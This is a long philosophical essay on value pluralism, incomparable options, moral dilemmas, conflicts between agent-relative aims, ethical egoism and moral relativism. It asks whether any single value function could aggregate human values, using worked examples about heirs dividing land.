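No study so far combines the strengths of these studies. A decisive one would recruit people from very different societies who had nothing to gain from the outcome. The researchers would check that everyone understood the case the same way and expected the same consequences from each option, as Peng and his colleagues tried to do. They would then ask participants to rank the options and state how much of one good they would give up for another, because a list of approved values would hide the conflicts that matter.

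The participants would next have to reflect for far longer than a weekend, with good information and the best arguments from each side. Different groups should hear the arguments in different orders, because Carlsmith worries that the order could determine what a person concludes. The researchers would also have to collect the final answers privately and repeat the questions months later, to distinguish people who had changed their minds from people who were going along with the group.

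Even this design depends on prior agreement about what counts as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement (revised March 2026) says it is premature to estimate with confidence how much disagreement is radical, partly because philosophers have not settled which shortcomings are relevant. They dispute, for example, whether emotion distorts moral judgement or sometimes improves it. If the researchers treat a southerner's anger at an insult as a distortion, they will expect it to disappear under ideal conditions, and his disagreement with the northerner may disappear with it. But he may regard his anger as the proper response and think the calm northerner has failed to see something.

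## Can one ethics contain conflicts that it cannot resolve?

The southerner who answers an insult and the northerner who walks away may each care about both honour and peace, and each may have to give up some of one for the other. If a sound ethics can leave such a conflict within one person unresolved, an aggregator might be unable to find a complete ranking for Cora alone, even before trying to combine her preferences with Ana's and Ben's.

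### Several values or one?

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none of which is the source of all the others. Its best-known defender, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969) that political thought depends on disagreement about ends, because people who agreed on ends would have only technical questions about means left.

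Berlin also warned against redescribing a loss so that it no longer looks like one. Someone may be right to give up some of his liberty to reduce other people's misery, but "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". The gain in justice may make up for the lost liberty, but the liberty is still lost. He thought people who call the result a different kind of freedom were confusing two values, perhaps because nearly all thinkers want to believe that all good things are compatible.

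Bernard Williams went further and thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic moral theory to capture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). He also contrasted conflicts of value with conflicts of belief. If I believe both that a train leaves at nine and that it leaves at ten, at least one belief is false, and I ought to think the conflict could in principle be eliminated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* explains that he held that rationality does not require us to think this about ethical conflicts. Someone who wants both liberty and equality is not mistaken merely because she cannot have as much of both as she wants.

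A monist, who recognises only one basic value, can reply that liberty and equality matter because they make people happy. When the two conflict, it is then a factual question which of them makes people happier. Pluralists find this hard to believe, but even if they are right that there are several basic values, it doesn't follow that anyone is unable to rank her options.

### Plural values and incomparable options

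Philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for what Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Three claims are easy to confuse:

- Two values are plural if neither is a form of the other or of some third value.
- Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both.
- Two options are incomparable if no overall comparison between them is true, so that neither is better and they are not equally good.

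Suppose Cora owned the land alone and cared about both feeding the living and honouring the dead. Her values would be plural, but they would have a common unit if she were always willing to give up exactly two tonnes of grain for each extra grave she could tend. Without a common unit, she could still judge the shrine and the farm to be better than a use that serves neither value. She could even have a complete ranking if she put the slightest honour to the dead ahead of any amount of grain.

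Berlin thought that comparison is possible without a common scale. He suspected that many degrees of freedom cannot be placed on a single scale, but he had no doubt that the average Swede of his time was freer than the average Romanian.

### The lawyer and the clarinettist

The most influential argument that some options are not better, worse or equally good comes from cases like one that the philosopher Joseph Raz described. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. Raz argued that they aren't equally good either. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives, the argument runs as follows:

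1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. Anything better than one of two equally good options is better than the other, so the original careers are not equally good.

A ten-pound note and two fives are different, because adding a penny to either side makes that side worth more. Cora's choice may be more like the choice between careers. If she cannot say whether the farm or the shrine would be better, learning that the soil is slightly more fertile than she thought probably won't help her decide.

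Critics usually question whether the judgements in steps 1 and 3 are definitely true. Perhaps one career is better and the chooser doesn't know enough to see it. Ignorance surely explains many hard choices, but it is a less plausible explanation when the chooser knows both lives well.

John Broome and others instead explain such cases by vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs does not settle. "Better" may have them too, so that it is neither true nor false that the musical career is better. This explanation has the advantage that everybody already accepts that some words are vague. Broome also argued that vagueness and incomparability cannot both exist, but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle his proof relies on.

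### Chang's fourth relation

Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better than, worse than or equal to the other, but denies that they are incomparable. She thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare. Her main example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they worked in such different fields that calling them exactly equal also seems wrong.

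To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are still comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with a very uncreative sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang claims that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Working back up the series one sculptor at a time, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

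Chang's argument looks uncomfortably like the argument that nobody is ever bald because losing one hair never makes anyone bald. She would have to show that her small steps are valid when the steps in the baldness argument are not. But the case for parity does not depend entirely on her argument. Derek Parfit reached a similar idea by comparing a poet and a novelist competing for a prize. He thought that they could be imprecisely equal, and that someone who knew all the facts would still find the comparison imprecise.

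Wlodek Rabinowicz gives parity a clearer meaning. On his account, x is better than y if rationality requires a person to prefer x, and the two are on a par if rationality permits her to prefer either. Anyone aggregating preferences should then expect to find pairs of options that a person may rationally rank either way.

### Sartre's student

Some conflicts seem to demand more of a person than a hard choice between careers does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* recounts Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces to avenge his brother and fight an evil enemy, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. Staying would certainly help her, while leaving might help a much larger cause.

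In a genuine moral dilemma, a person ought to do each of two things and can do each, but she cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The student's predicament is not a genuine dilemma if one duty is stronger and he merely doesn't know which. Critics argue that genuine dilemmas are impossible because they lead to a contradiction:

1. The student ought to join.
2. He ought to stay.
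3. He cannot both join and stay.
4. If someone ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both A and B. (Philosophers call this agglomeration.)
5. If someone ought to do something, she can do it.
6. From 1, 2 and 4, the student ought to both join and stay.
7. From 3 and 5, it is not the case that he ought to both join and stay.

Williams rejected agglomeration. In a passage quoted in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011), he observed that a person aware of such a conflict thinks he ought to do each of the two things but not that he ought to do both, just as he can do each but not both. Others, including E. J. Lemmon, kept agglomeration and denied that "ought" implies "can".

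Williams's rejection of agglomeration suits the student's case but blocks reasonable inferences in others. Beirlaen gives the example of Smith, whose country requires him to fight or perform alternative service, and who as a pacifist ought not to fight. Clearly he ought to perform the alternative service, but the standard derivation uses agglomeration to combine his two obligations. Beirlaen therefore proposes combining obligations only when the person can fulfil them together.

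Beirlaen's rule preserves the inference about Smith but needs further limits. The derivation also uses the principle that a person ought to do whatever follows logically from what she ought to do. If the student ought to join, then he ought to join or dance. He can satisfy that obligation while staying at home, so by the rule he ought to stay and also join or dance. Since he cannot both stay and join, he could do this only by dancing, so he ought to dance.

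Critics of dilemmas have another argument, which does not use agglomeration. Joining makes it impossible to stay. If people ought to do whatever their obligatory acts necessarily bring about, the student ought not to stay. But he also ought to stay, so staying is both required and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the stronger argument, because its principles are harder to deny. Defenders of dilemmas usually deny that an obligation extends to everything that fulfilling it necessarily brings about. This denial has some appeal apart from its use in defending dilemmas. An army medic who ought to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will necessarily cause him agony, but it sounds wrong to say that she ought to cause him agony.

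### Rules that can conflict

Ruth Marcus defended dilemmas by defining a set of moral rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone can obey all of them in every situation that arises there. Suppose Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at a distant gym, both at seven. The rule that people should keep their promises is still consistent, because there could be a world where promises never clash. Williams contrasted such cases with that of a man who believes that he ought to avoid all blood sports and also that he ought to go foxhunting. The man could not do both in any possible world.

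Under Marcus's definition, an ethics can contain dilemmas without being incoherent in the way that the foxhunter's is. But the definition gives little help to a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences and also tell the court when he lies under oath. These duties would not conflict if clients never committed perjury, but in this world they often do, and her rules don't tell her which to follow. If an ethics is supposed to tell people what to do, that is a serious defect, though not a logical one.

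### Why regret remains

Williams and Marcus also appealed to what people feel afterwards. If the student joins, he will feel guilty about leaving his mother, and if he stays, he will feel guilty about abandoning the fight. Both reactions seem appropriate. If guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, he does wrong whatever he chooses.

Defenders of a single ranking reply that the student ought to feel regret, not guilt. The medic can regret the soldier's pain intensely and still know that she did right. Insisting that the student should feel guilt assumes that he acted wrongly, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Owing an apology doesn't prove it either, because, as *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) points out, a person may owe one after doing the right thing. Someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a stranger in need should still try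 to make it up to the person she let down.

Even guilt is sometimes understandable when a person has done nothing wrong. In an example by Terrance McConnell, a careful driver named Bill kills a boy who has sledged under his car. Bill was not at fault, but most of us would find it disturbing if he calmly announced that he had nothing to feel guilty about.

People also feel regret when the comparison is easy, as the art lover did after sacrificing one painting to save five. James Griffin noted that what a person gives up may be irreplaceable even if what she gets is better. A complete ranking can therefore be consistent with Berlin's point that losses remain.

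Williams held that a moral obligation is one reason among others and that other reasons can defeat it. As Fives (2024) argues in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, Williams must still explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Regret seems to be weak evidence for dilemmas, because both those who accept them and those who deny them can explain it.

Dilemmas also needn't involve incomparable values. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will die and threatens to kill both if she refuses. She may value their lives equally, in which case her options are comparable. Philosophers who deny that dilemmas exist say that she is required only to save one child or the other. Most people would say the same about a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, but it is harder to accept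 when saving one child means condemning the other.

Incomparable options need not create a dilemma. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes Thomas Nagel's argument that sources of value are not always comparable, so some conflicts between them may have no resolution and dilemmas can arise. But if neither of two options is worse, morality may permit either, in which case neither choice is wrong.

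### What a value function can represent

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), a paper on AI, infers from Berlin's pluralism that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because there are no correct weights to find. The lack of correct weights is not enough to show this. A function can combine several values, and someone who gives one value absolute priority over another can rank every option without a common unit. If some options are incomparable, a complete ranking is impossible, but a partial one is still possible.

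A set of functions can represent a partial ranking, much as Sen's range of weights allowed rough comparisons between people. Suppose Cora gives each use of the land two scores from 0 to 10, one for how well it honours the dead and one for how well it feeds the living. She thinks any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable for the dead, with the rest going to the living.

| | Dead | Living | Total if the dead get 0.4 | Total if the dead get 0.6 |
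|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrine | 8 | 1 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Farm | 1 | 8 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Farm with better soil | 1 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Wood | 0 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

On every admissible weight, all the other options score higher than the wood, and the better farm scores higher than the original. Whether either farm scores higher than the shrine depends on which weight is used, so neither farm is ranked against the shrine. Raz's careers example has the same pattern, and the same set of functions fits it whether the missing ranking comes from incomparability, parity or vagueness.

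Such a set can also rank gambles whose outcomes it cannot rank. In a case adapted from Caspar Hare, Cora chooses between two lottery tickets that depend on the same toss of a fair coin. The first gives her a slightly improved farm if the coin lands heads and a slightly improved shrine if it lands tails. The second gives her the ordinary shrine for heads and the ordinary farm for tails. However the coin lands, she may be unable to say which ticket gave the better result. But every admissible function gives the first ticket a higher expected value, because it offers an improved version of each option with the same probability. Hare argued that someone in Cora's position should choose the first ticket.

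Genuine dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong, are harder to represent with a utility function. *The Asymmetry Argument* describes a strong claim that for every moral theory, including theories based on duties, some utility function can reproduce its verdicts. But if an act is right when no available act scores higher, then at least one of finitely many acts is always right, so the function can't reproduce the verdict that all of them are wrong. It could still identify which wrong act is least bad.

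### Does every choice reveal an exchange rate?

A natural objection is that Cora has to do something with the land, and if she builds the shrine, she shows that she values honouring the dead more than the food she gave up, even if she says the two can't be compared. Spizzirri makes a related point about AI systems that keep several objectives separate. When such a system acts, something must select one option, and Spizzirri thinks this requires hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision each time.

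The objection assumes that people choose only what they think is best or tied for best. Sen proposed a weaker standard: a choice is justified if no available option is better. Cora could then build either the shrine or the farm without deciding how to weigh the dead against the living.

Her other choices could even be impossible to explain with a single function. Suppose that once she has planned a shrine, she will not switch to a slightly improved farm, and that if she had planned a farm, she would not have switched to a slightly improved shrine. A function that explains the first refusal must score the shrine at least as high as the improved farm, and so above the ordinary farm. One that explains the second must score the ordinary farm above the ordinary shrine, so no function can explain both. A defender of exchange rates could reply that making a plan changed her values. That is possible,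 but then her choice created the rate instead of revealing it.

This freedom could let a clarinettist switch to a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down, and then to a musical career slightly worse than the one she left. Each switch may seem permissible, but she ends up worse off than she began. Broome replies that her position is puzzling only if she endorses all these decisions at once. *Is incomparability a problem for anyone* (Hsieh, 2007) also defends justified choice between incomparable options, and replies in part that success in a career may require commitment to what is good about it. The clarinettist can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down, and that rule needs no exchange rate.

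The best argument for a rate comes from choices a person makes together. Suppose Cora has two fields and can put one grave in each. A grave in the north field would mean giving up three tonnes of grain, and one in the south field would mean giving up one. If she puts a grave only in the north field, she could reverse both decisions and have the same number of graves with two more tonnes of grain. Choosing only the north field is therefore a mistake if she cares only about graves and grain.

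But this rules out only one of her four plans. She could reasonably have no graves, one in the south field or one in each. An observer could explain the first plan by a rate below one tonne per grave, the second by a rate between one and three, and the third by a rate above three. A rate can fit her plan even if she never used it. People who want to avoid waste must coordinate their choices, but coordination can still allow a wide range of rates.

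According to Spizzirri, a system that chooses arbitrarily gives up its claim to follow human values. That would be true if the system chose this way among all its options, but it seems too strong if the values have already excluded the worse ones. For example, Cora's values might permit both the shrine and the farm but forbid the wood.

### A compromise between moral theories

Someone may also be torn between whole moral theories. In the footbridge case, a utilitarian would push the man, while a strict believer in duties would refuse. In 2025 the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a compromise he called Dutilitarianism, in which both consequences and duties make acts right or wrong.

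Peterson treats the theories like voters who rank acts, so that Arrow's theorem applies to them. According to his abstract on PhilPeople, any attempt to combine the two theories makes one of them a "dictator theory" that settles the combined ranking alone. Seidel (2026), in *How to make progress in moral theory*, explains that this result requires at least three acts and conditions like Arrow's. Peterson prefers to give up completeness and accept that acts can be right or wrong to a degree, so pushing the man might be partly right and partly wrong.

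Seidel argues that Dutilitarianism does not need rescuing. A moral theory specifies which acts are right and explains why, but Arrow's framework covers only the verdicts. Suppose a combined theory always gives the utilitarian verdict. When keeping a promise also has the best consequences, the act could still be right because it keeps a promise. Duties would then partly explain why acts are right, even though every verdict matched utilitarianism's. Seidel adds that different versions of Dutilitarianism could have different dictators, some utilitarian and some based on duty, so the versions taken together could be a compromise.

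These replies may show that the view is coherent, but they will disappoint anyone who wanted a compromise about the footbridge. In Seidel's example, consequences prevail whenever the theories disagree. Other versions of the view favour duty, but this hardly helps, since a person who adopts one version gets only that version's verdicts.

Seidel raises what seem to be better objections in footnotes. When a group votes, there is no standard outside the procedure for judging the result. Moral philosophers do have one, because they want a theory that fits the judgements they have most reason to accept. They also have little reason to require independence of irrelevant alternatives, which many theories already violate, especially theories about the size of future populations.

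Peterson's degrees of rightness also have a drawback, because the person on the footbridge must still either push or not. The philosophers Andrić and Tanyi, replying to his earlier defence of such degrees, argue that a theory can include every moral consideration in its analysis and still give a plain verdict.

A more familiar compromise forbids killing one person to save five but permits it to save a million. It settles every case without letting either theory always prevail, because it uses the size of the stakes as well as the two theories' rankings of the options. But someone has to set the threshold for when killing is permitted. Utilitarians would put it just above one life and strict believers in duty would accept no threshold, so choosing a number in between requires a reason that neither theory supplies.

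## Can two people oppose each other and both be right?

Even if a utilitarian ought to push the man off the footbridge to save five people, it does not obviously follow that he must let her. If the same ethics requires her to push and permits him to fight back, they can oppose each other without either making a mistake. Many philosophers have thought that no acceptable ethics could allow this. If one can, then even people who share an ethics may have no common ranking of outcomes for an aggregator to find.

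### Two candidates for president

Much of the debate concerns ethical egoism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines as the view that a person morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises her self-interest. Few philosophers accept this view, but it makes a good test case because a single principle sets people against each other so directly. In *The Moral Point of View* (1958), Kurt Baier imagined B and K, rival candidates for president. Only one can win, and each would gain from killing the other. Baier argued that egoism then leads to a contradiction, roughly as follows:

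1. B ought to kill K, because it is in B's interest.
2. K ought to stop B, because that is in K's interest.
3. It is wrong to stop someone from doing what he ought to do.
4. So it is wrong for K to stop B (from 1 and 3).
5. But it is not wrong for K to stop B, because he ought to (from 2).

An egoist must accept steps 1 and 2 but has no reason to accept step 3. SIUE's *Baier*, a set of teaching notes, gives the natural reply that stopping B is right for K because it serves K's interest. Saying that the two men have opposite duties differs from saying that a single act, such as the killing of Caesar, was both right and wrong.

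According to Kalin (1975), in *Two Kinds of Moral Reasoning*, Baier later revised his principle to say that one ought never to aim at preventing another person from doing what he ought. Even this seems too strong for ordinary morality. A prosecutor with good evidence ought to seek a conviction, and the defence lawyer ought to try to prevent one. Baier could answer that both lawyers have their duties because trials work better when each side has an advocate. Their opposition serves a purpose they share, whereas B's and K's attempts at murder would serve no shared purpose.

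This answer fits Baier's deeper objection that morality exists to settle conflicts of interest, and egoism leaves them unsettled. Philosophical Disquisitions (2009) gives the example of an heir who considers killing his grandfather to stop him from changing his will. A morality that regulates such conflicts must protect the grandfather's interests as well as the heir's. Some philosophers go further and require a moral theory to supply one neutral ranking of actions for everyone to follow when interests conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such requirements contentious and notes that an egoist can avoid them by talking about what people have most reason to do instead of what is morally right.

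Baier's demand is convincing about murder, but a morality can regulate a conflict without deciding who should win. A morality that forbids both candidates to kill and permits both to campaign does much of what Baier wanted, and B and K may still both be right to try to defeat each other.

### Wanting an opponent to try

Brian Medlin objected to egoism on different grounds in 1957. *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* (Hauptli, 2013) explains that Medlin thought people use ultimate moral principles to express their attitudes and produce similar ones in others, and that he did not regard these principles as true or false. Suppose Brian tells Tom, Dick and Harry that everyone should look after himself alone. According to Medlin, Brian expresses a desire for himself to come out on top and no concern for the other three, but also a desire for Tom to come out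 on top and no concern for Brian, Dick or Harry. He expresses the same attitudes in favour of Dick and of Harry. These attitudes are incompatible, and anyone who held them all would not know what to do. Medlin also thought it odd for an egoist to preach egoism, since his converts would then pursue their own interests against his.

John Hospers replied in 1961 that Brian need only hope that each of them *tries* to come out on top. A spectator who enjoys a hard-fought match can hope both sides try to win without wanting both to win. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ethical Egoism* (2020) suggests the same refinement for rival candidates, who cannot both win but can both try. Hospers admitted that this may weaken egoism somewhat, since an egoist who hoped everyone would try hard would be wishing for trouble.

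Kalin's reply was better because it does not require the egoist to want any such thing. A chess player may see that her opponent ought to move his bishop and put her in check, and sit quietly hoping that he won't notice. She can judge that this is his best move without wanting him to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar comparison in discussing two people who would each benefit from going to a hockey game with one seat left. Under egoism, each of them ought to go, but this does not imply that both ought to be there, because egoism has no neutral ranking of the outcomes.

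Kalin's reply assumes that judging what someone ought to do is different from wanting him to do it. Medlin denied this for ultimate moral principles. A defender of Medlin could say that the chess player's "ought" is about strategy, not morality. Egoists would also have trouble using moral language in many of the ways people normally do. They could hardly blame K for losing the election on purpose if his defeat helped them, or justify themselves to K by explaining that they had gained from it. These are reasons to doubt that egoism is a moral theory, but they do not show that it is inconsistent.

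### One principle, opposed aims

G. E. Moore argued that egoism contradicts itself, because if it is good that I have something, everyone has a reason to help me get it. C. D. Broad replied that equally pleasant experiences could be equally good whoever had them, even if each person ought to be concerned only with her own. Egoists deny that everyone must always promote the good, but Broad pointed out that anyone who believes in strict duties denies it too.

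Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, states the distinction more generally. An aim is agent-neutral if everyone shares it, such as the aim that children do not starve. It is agent-relative if it refers to the person who has it, such as the aim that *my* children do not starve. Aims of either kind may concern what people do as well as what happens. For example, I may want to look after my children myself, not just to have somebody look after them.

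Suppose Ana and Ben both believe that parents should put their own children first, and each has a daughter applying for the last place at a school. By that principle, Ana should try to get the place for her daughter, and Ben should try to get it for his. They accept the same principle, know the same facts and are not being selfish, but they want opposite outcomes. Conflicts like this would remain even if all rational agents converged on one set of principles, as Smith once hoped they would.

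No single ranking can represent both parents' aims, because it would have to place each girl's admission above the other's. An aggregator could use one ranking for Ana and another for Ben, but combining them would require a judgement about whose child matters more or whose need is greater, and the parents' shared principle doesn't include one. So an ethics could bind every rational agent without giving an aggregator a single value function.

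A consequentialist might answer that the principle needs a neutral justification. Perhaps parents should favour their own children because children in general do better when someone takes special responsibility for them. In that case there would be a neutral ranking, and a school could use it to write admission rules. This argument explains much of parental partiality, but it will not satisfy Ana if she thinks she owes her daughter special care even when doing so makes children in general worse off.

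### The parents' dilemma

Parfit's most interesting argument against such principles does not assume that everyone should care equally about all children. Suppose Ana and Ben can each provide a benefit worth 10 to their own child or one worth 15 to the other's child. Neither can influence what the other does. The outcomes are:

| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Ana's child |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana helps her own child** | Ana's child 10, Ben's child 10 | Ana's child 25, Ben's child 0 |
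| **Ana helps Ben's child** | Ana's child 0, Ben's child 25 | Ana's child 15, Ben's child 15 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana's child gets 10 more if Ana helps her own child. If Ben helps his own, her child gets 10 instead of 0, and if he helps hers, her child gets 25 instead of 15. The same is true for Ben. So if each does what is best for their own child, both children get 10, but both would get 15 if each parent helped the other's child.

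This has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own interest both do worse than if neither had. But Ana and Ben are trying to do their duty to their children. In Parfit's extreme version, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. Two children survive if both save one of their own, compared with six if both save three of the other's.

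Parfit calls a theory with this result "directly collectively self-defeating". By his definition, which Adams (1989) quotes in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, it is certain that if everyone successfully follows such a theory, they will cause the aims it gives each person to be worse achieved than if nobody had successfully followed it. The parents end up with the worse outcome because they both succeed in doing what the theory requires of them, not because they misunderstood their duty or lacked the will to do it.

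In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit (1979) argues that agent-neutral theories such as act consequentialism avoid direct self-defeat by definition, because they give everyone the same aims. If Ana and Ben cared equally about both children, each would provide the benefit worth 15, so each child would get it.

Parfit argues that his objection to the parents' principle does not assume consequentialism, because the outcome is worse by the parents' own agent-relative standards. Suppose only Ana had a choice, and she gave her own child 10 instead of giving Ben's child 15. The total benefit would be smaller, but her principle would not be self-defeating, because her own child would do better. In the dilemma, where both parents choose, each child does worse than if both parents had acted differently.

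### Is self-defeat a refutation?

Someone who believes parents should always favour their own children could say that Ana and Ben have at least avoided acting wrongly. Parfit answers that this assumes the principle is correct, which the dilemma puts in doubt. He adds that duties to children serve a purpose beyond obedience. Ana has hers partly because it matters how her child does.

A better defence borrows a reply from defenders of self-interest. When everyone pursues self-interest in a prisoner's dilemma, everyone ends up worse off, but a defender of self-interest can reply that her theory is only about what is rational for each individual and was never meant as a code for a group. Parfit thinks that most moral theories can't use this defence. Kantians ask what each person could rationally will everyone to do, and no parent could rationally will that everyone favour their own children when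 this is worse for every child. Constructivists regard morality as a code that members of a society create or could rationally agree to. On either view, morality has to cover how we should all act, and the parents' principle is a poor guide to that.

Parfit therefore proposes a revision in which all parents facing these dilemmas should ideally give no priority to their own children. If some parents will not cooperate, the others should still give their own children no priority, provided enough of them will do so to make their children better off than if everyone had favoured their own.

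Suppose ten parents can each either give 10 to their own child or divide 15 equally among the other nine children. If nobody shares, every child gets 10. If seven parents share, each sharer's child gets 15/9 from each of the six other sharers, which also comes to 10. If eight share, their children get about 11.7 each, more than if nobody had shared. The children of the two parents who refuse get about 23.3 each, 10 from their own parent and 15/9 from each of the eight sharers. Parfit would say that these two parents act wrongly, because their children benefit at the expense of the others.

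The original principle already recommends something similar when parents can talk. Ana can promise to help Ben's child if he promises to help hers. If he will help only because she has promised, promising is the best thing she can do for her own child. Parfit takes this as a sign that common-sense morality supports his revision, but one could also conclude that this morality needs no revision when people can make reliable promises. The principle does still seem to need changing for the two strangers who cannot communicate. Parfit accepts that parents who love their children may be unable to let one of them die to save three of someone else's. He thinks such love is worth keeping even though it will sometimes have terrible results.

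Parfit's argument applies only when some alternative would be better for both parents' children, and no alternative gives both girls the last school place. Parfit also considered a simpler revision, under which everyone would try to achieve everyone's aims, but he acknowledged that the argument from self-defeat does not establish it. Such a rule would better achieve people's aims on the whole, but not every person's aims. So the dilemma gives parents a good reason to limit their partiality, but does not show that every agent-relative conflict has a neutral solution.

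### Conflicts that morality permits

Two people can also both be right to oppose each other if morality permits, but does not require, each to act. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described a right of nature, the liberty of each person to use his own power as he wills to preserve his life. He thought that without a government, this gives everyone a right to everything, including other people's bodies. Such a right does not oblige anyone else to cooperate. Hobbes also held that a justly condemned man may resist his executioners, so neither he nor the sovereign who has him killed does wrong.

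The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld later explained how such rights can coexist. A person has a liberty to do something if she has no duty not to do it, and she has a claim if someone else has a duty to her. Two pedestrians who see a banknote on the pavement may each be at liberty to pick it up, although only one of them can. If each had a claim to the note, each would have a duty to leave it for the other.

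Innocent threats are a harder case. Suppose a villain has attached a device to each of two strangers, and each device will kill the other stranger in an hour unless its wearer dies first. Neither stranger did anything to cause this, and neither can survive any other way. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that a person may kill an innocent threat in self-defence, because the threat will otherwise violate her right not to be killed. This reasoning seems to permit each stranger to kill the other. Michael Otsuka objected in 1994 that someone who threatens another without acting or being at fault is morally like a bystander, whom nobody may kill to save herself. On his view, apparently neither stranger may kill the other, even though both will then die.

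Thomson's view may seem unfair to the slower stranger, but on Otsuka's view both must accept death when one could live. The strangers might do better to toss a coin, if each could trust the other to accept the result. But if they cannot communicate, neither seems to have done anything to lose the liberty to save herself. A consistent ethics can therefore permit both to fight, and a bystander could regret the death of either without thinking the survivor had done wrong.

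Hillel Steiner argued in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that a genuine set of rights must be "compossible", meaning that everyone can fulfil all the corresponding duties together. If Ana had a right that others leave a piece of land clear for her farm, and Cora had the same right for her shrine, neither could use the land without violating the other's right. To avoid such conflicts, Steiner treated rights as titles to particular things at particular places and times. If no two people have exclusive control of the same thing at the same time, their duties need not conflict.

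People who disagree about what is best could then use rights to settle who decides without settling who is right. But Jeremy Waldron argued in 1989 that rights protect important interests, and that because each interest can give rise to many duties, those duties are bound to clash sometimes. A right not to suffer torture might require others to refrain from it, investigate it and rescue its victims, and a government may be unable to do all three for everyone. Steiner could avoid such clashes by recognising fewer rights. He would also need an argument for who should get which titles in the first place, and the three heirs already share the same title as joint owners.

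His requirement also concerns claims and their duties, so it does not rule out a liberty to compete. Even if Cora alone owned the land, Ana could rightly try to persuade her to sell it, and Cora could rightly refuse.

### Moralities with local authority

The parents' principle applies to everyone, although it gives different people different aims. Anyone who knows the facts can work out that Ana should help her daughter and Ben should help his. The principle therefore passes a test described in the National Academies' *Moral Epistemology*, which requires a moral question about what someone should do to have the same answer no matter who in the moral community asks it. The essay leaves open whether that community is one culture, all human beings or all rational beings. Moral relativists can accept the test within a culture or group, but they deny that one set of moral principles applies to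 everyone.

In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Gilbert Harman argued that morality is based on implicit agreements, in which members of a group intend to act in certain ways on the understanding that the others intend to do the same. He held that judgements about what a person morally ought to do make sense only in relation to such an agreement. He imagined a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. We can call this man an enemy and try to stop him, but Harman thought it would be odd to say that he morally ought not to kill his victim, because he has no reason to care about our agreement.

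Harman argued that his theory explains why people usually regard harming someone as worse than failing to help. Rich and poor alike benefit from an agreement not to harm each other, but a strong duty to help would mostly benefit the poor and weak. People with unequal power would therefore tend to agree on a strong duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help. This history is plausible, but it could make a reader less confident in the distinction. If we accept a weak duty to help only because the rich had more bargaining power, we may have a reason to strengthen that duty.

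David Wong's *Natural Moralities* (2006) defends a more limited relativism. He holds that morality's functions include making cooperation possible and helping people lead worthwhile lives, and that these functions and human nature rule out many moralities. An adequate morality must include some norm of reciprocity, for example, and must be justifiable to the people who live under it without relying on falsehoods. Wong thinks several moralities meet such conditions. One may put individual rights first, and another community and relationships. A person who understands both may come to doubt that hers is the only reasonable one.

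Wong's view fits well with the evidence that societies share many values but rank them differently. Its weak point is its account of what morality is for. If one society defines a worthwhile life by freedom and another by fulfilling one's role in a family, each may conclude that the other's morality fails to serve its purpose. Wong needs a description of morality's functions that is specific enough to exclude cruel moralities without favouring one of the adequate ones.

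### Reasons from a perspective

Velleman (2015), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, starts from the observations that people have lived by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has shown any one set of norms to be universally valid. He accepts that this does not prove relativism, but it leads him to ask how a morality could have real authority over the members of one community and none over anyone else.

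Velleman compares "wrong" with "tall". Calling someone tall makes no sense without a comparison group, since a man who is tall for an Mbuti hunter-gatherer from central Africa may not be tall for a Kikuyu from Kenya. In his example, the Kikuyu say female circumcision is permissible and the Mbuti say it is wrong. Both may be right, because the Kikuyu are talking about what is wrong for the Kikuyu and the Mbuti about what is wrong for the Mbuti.

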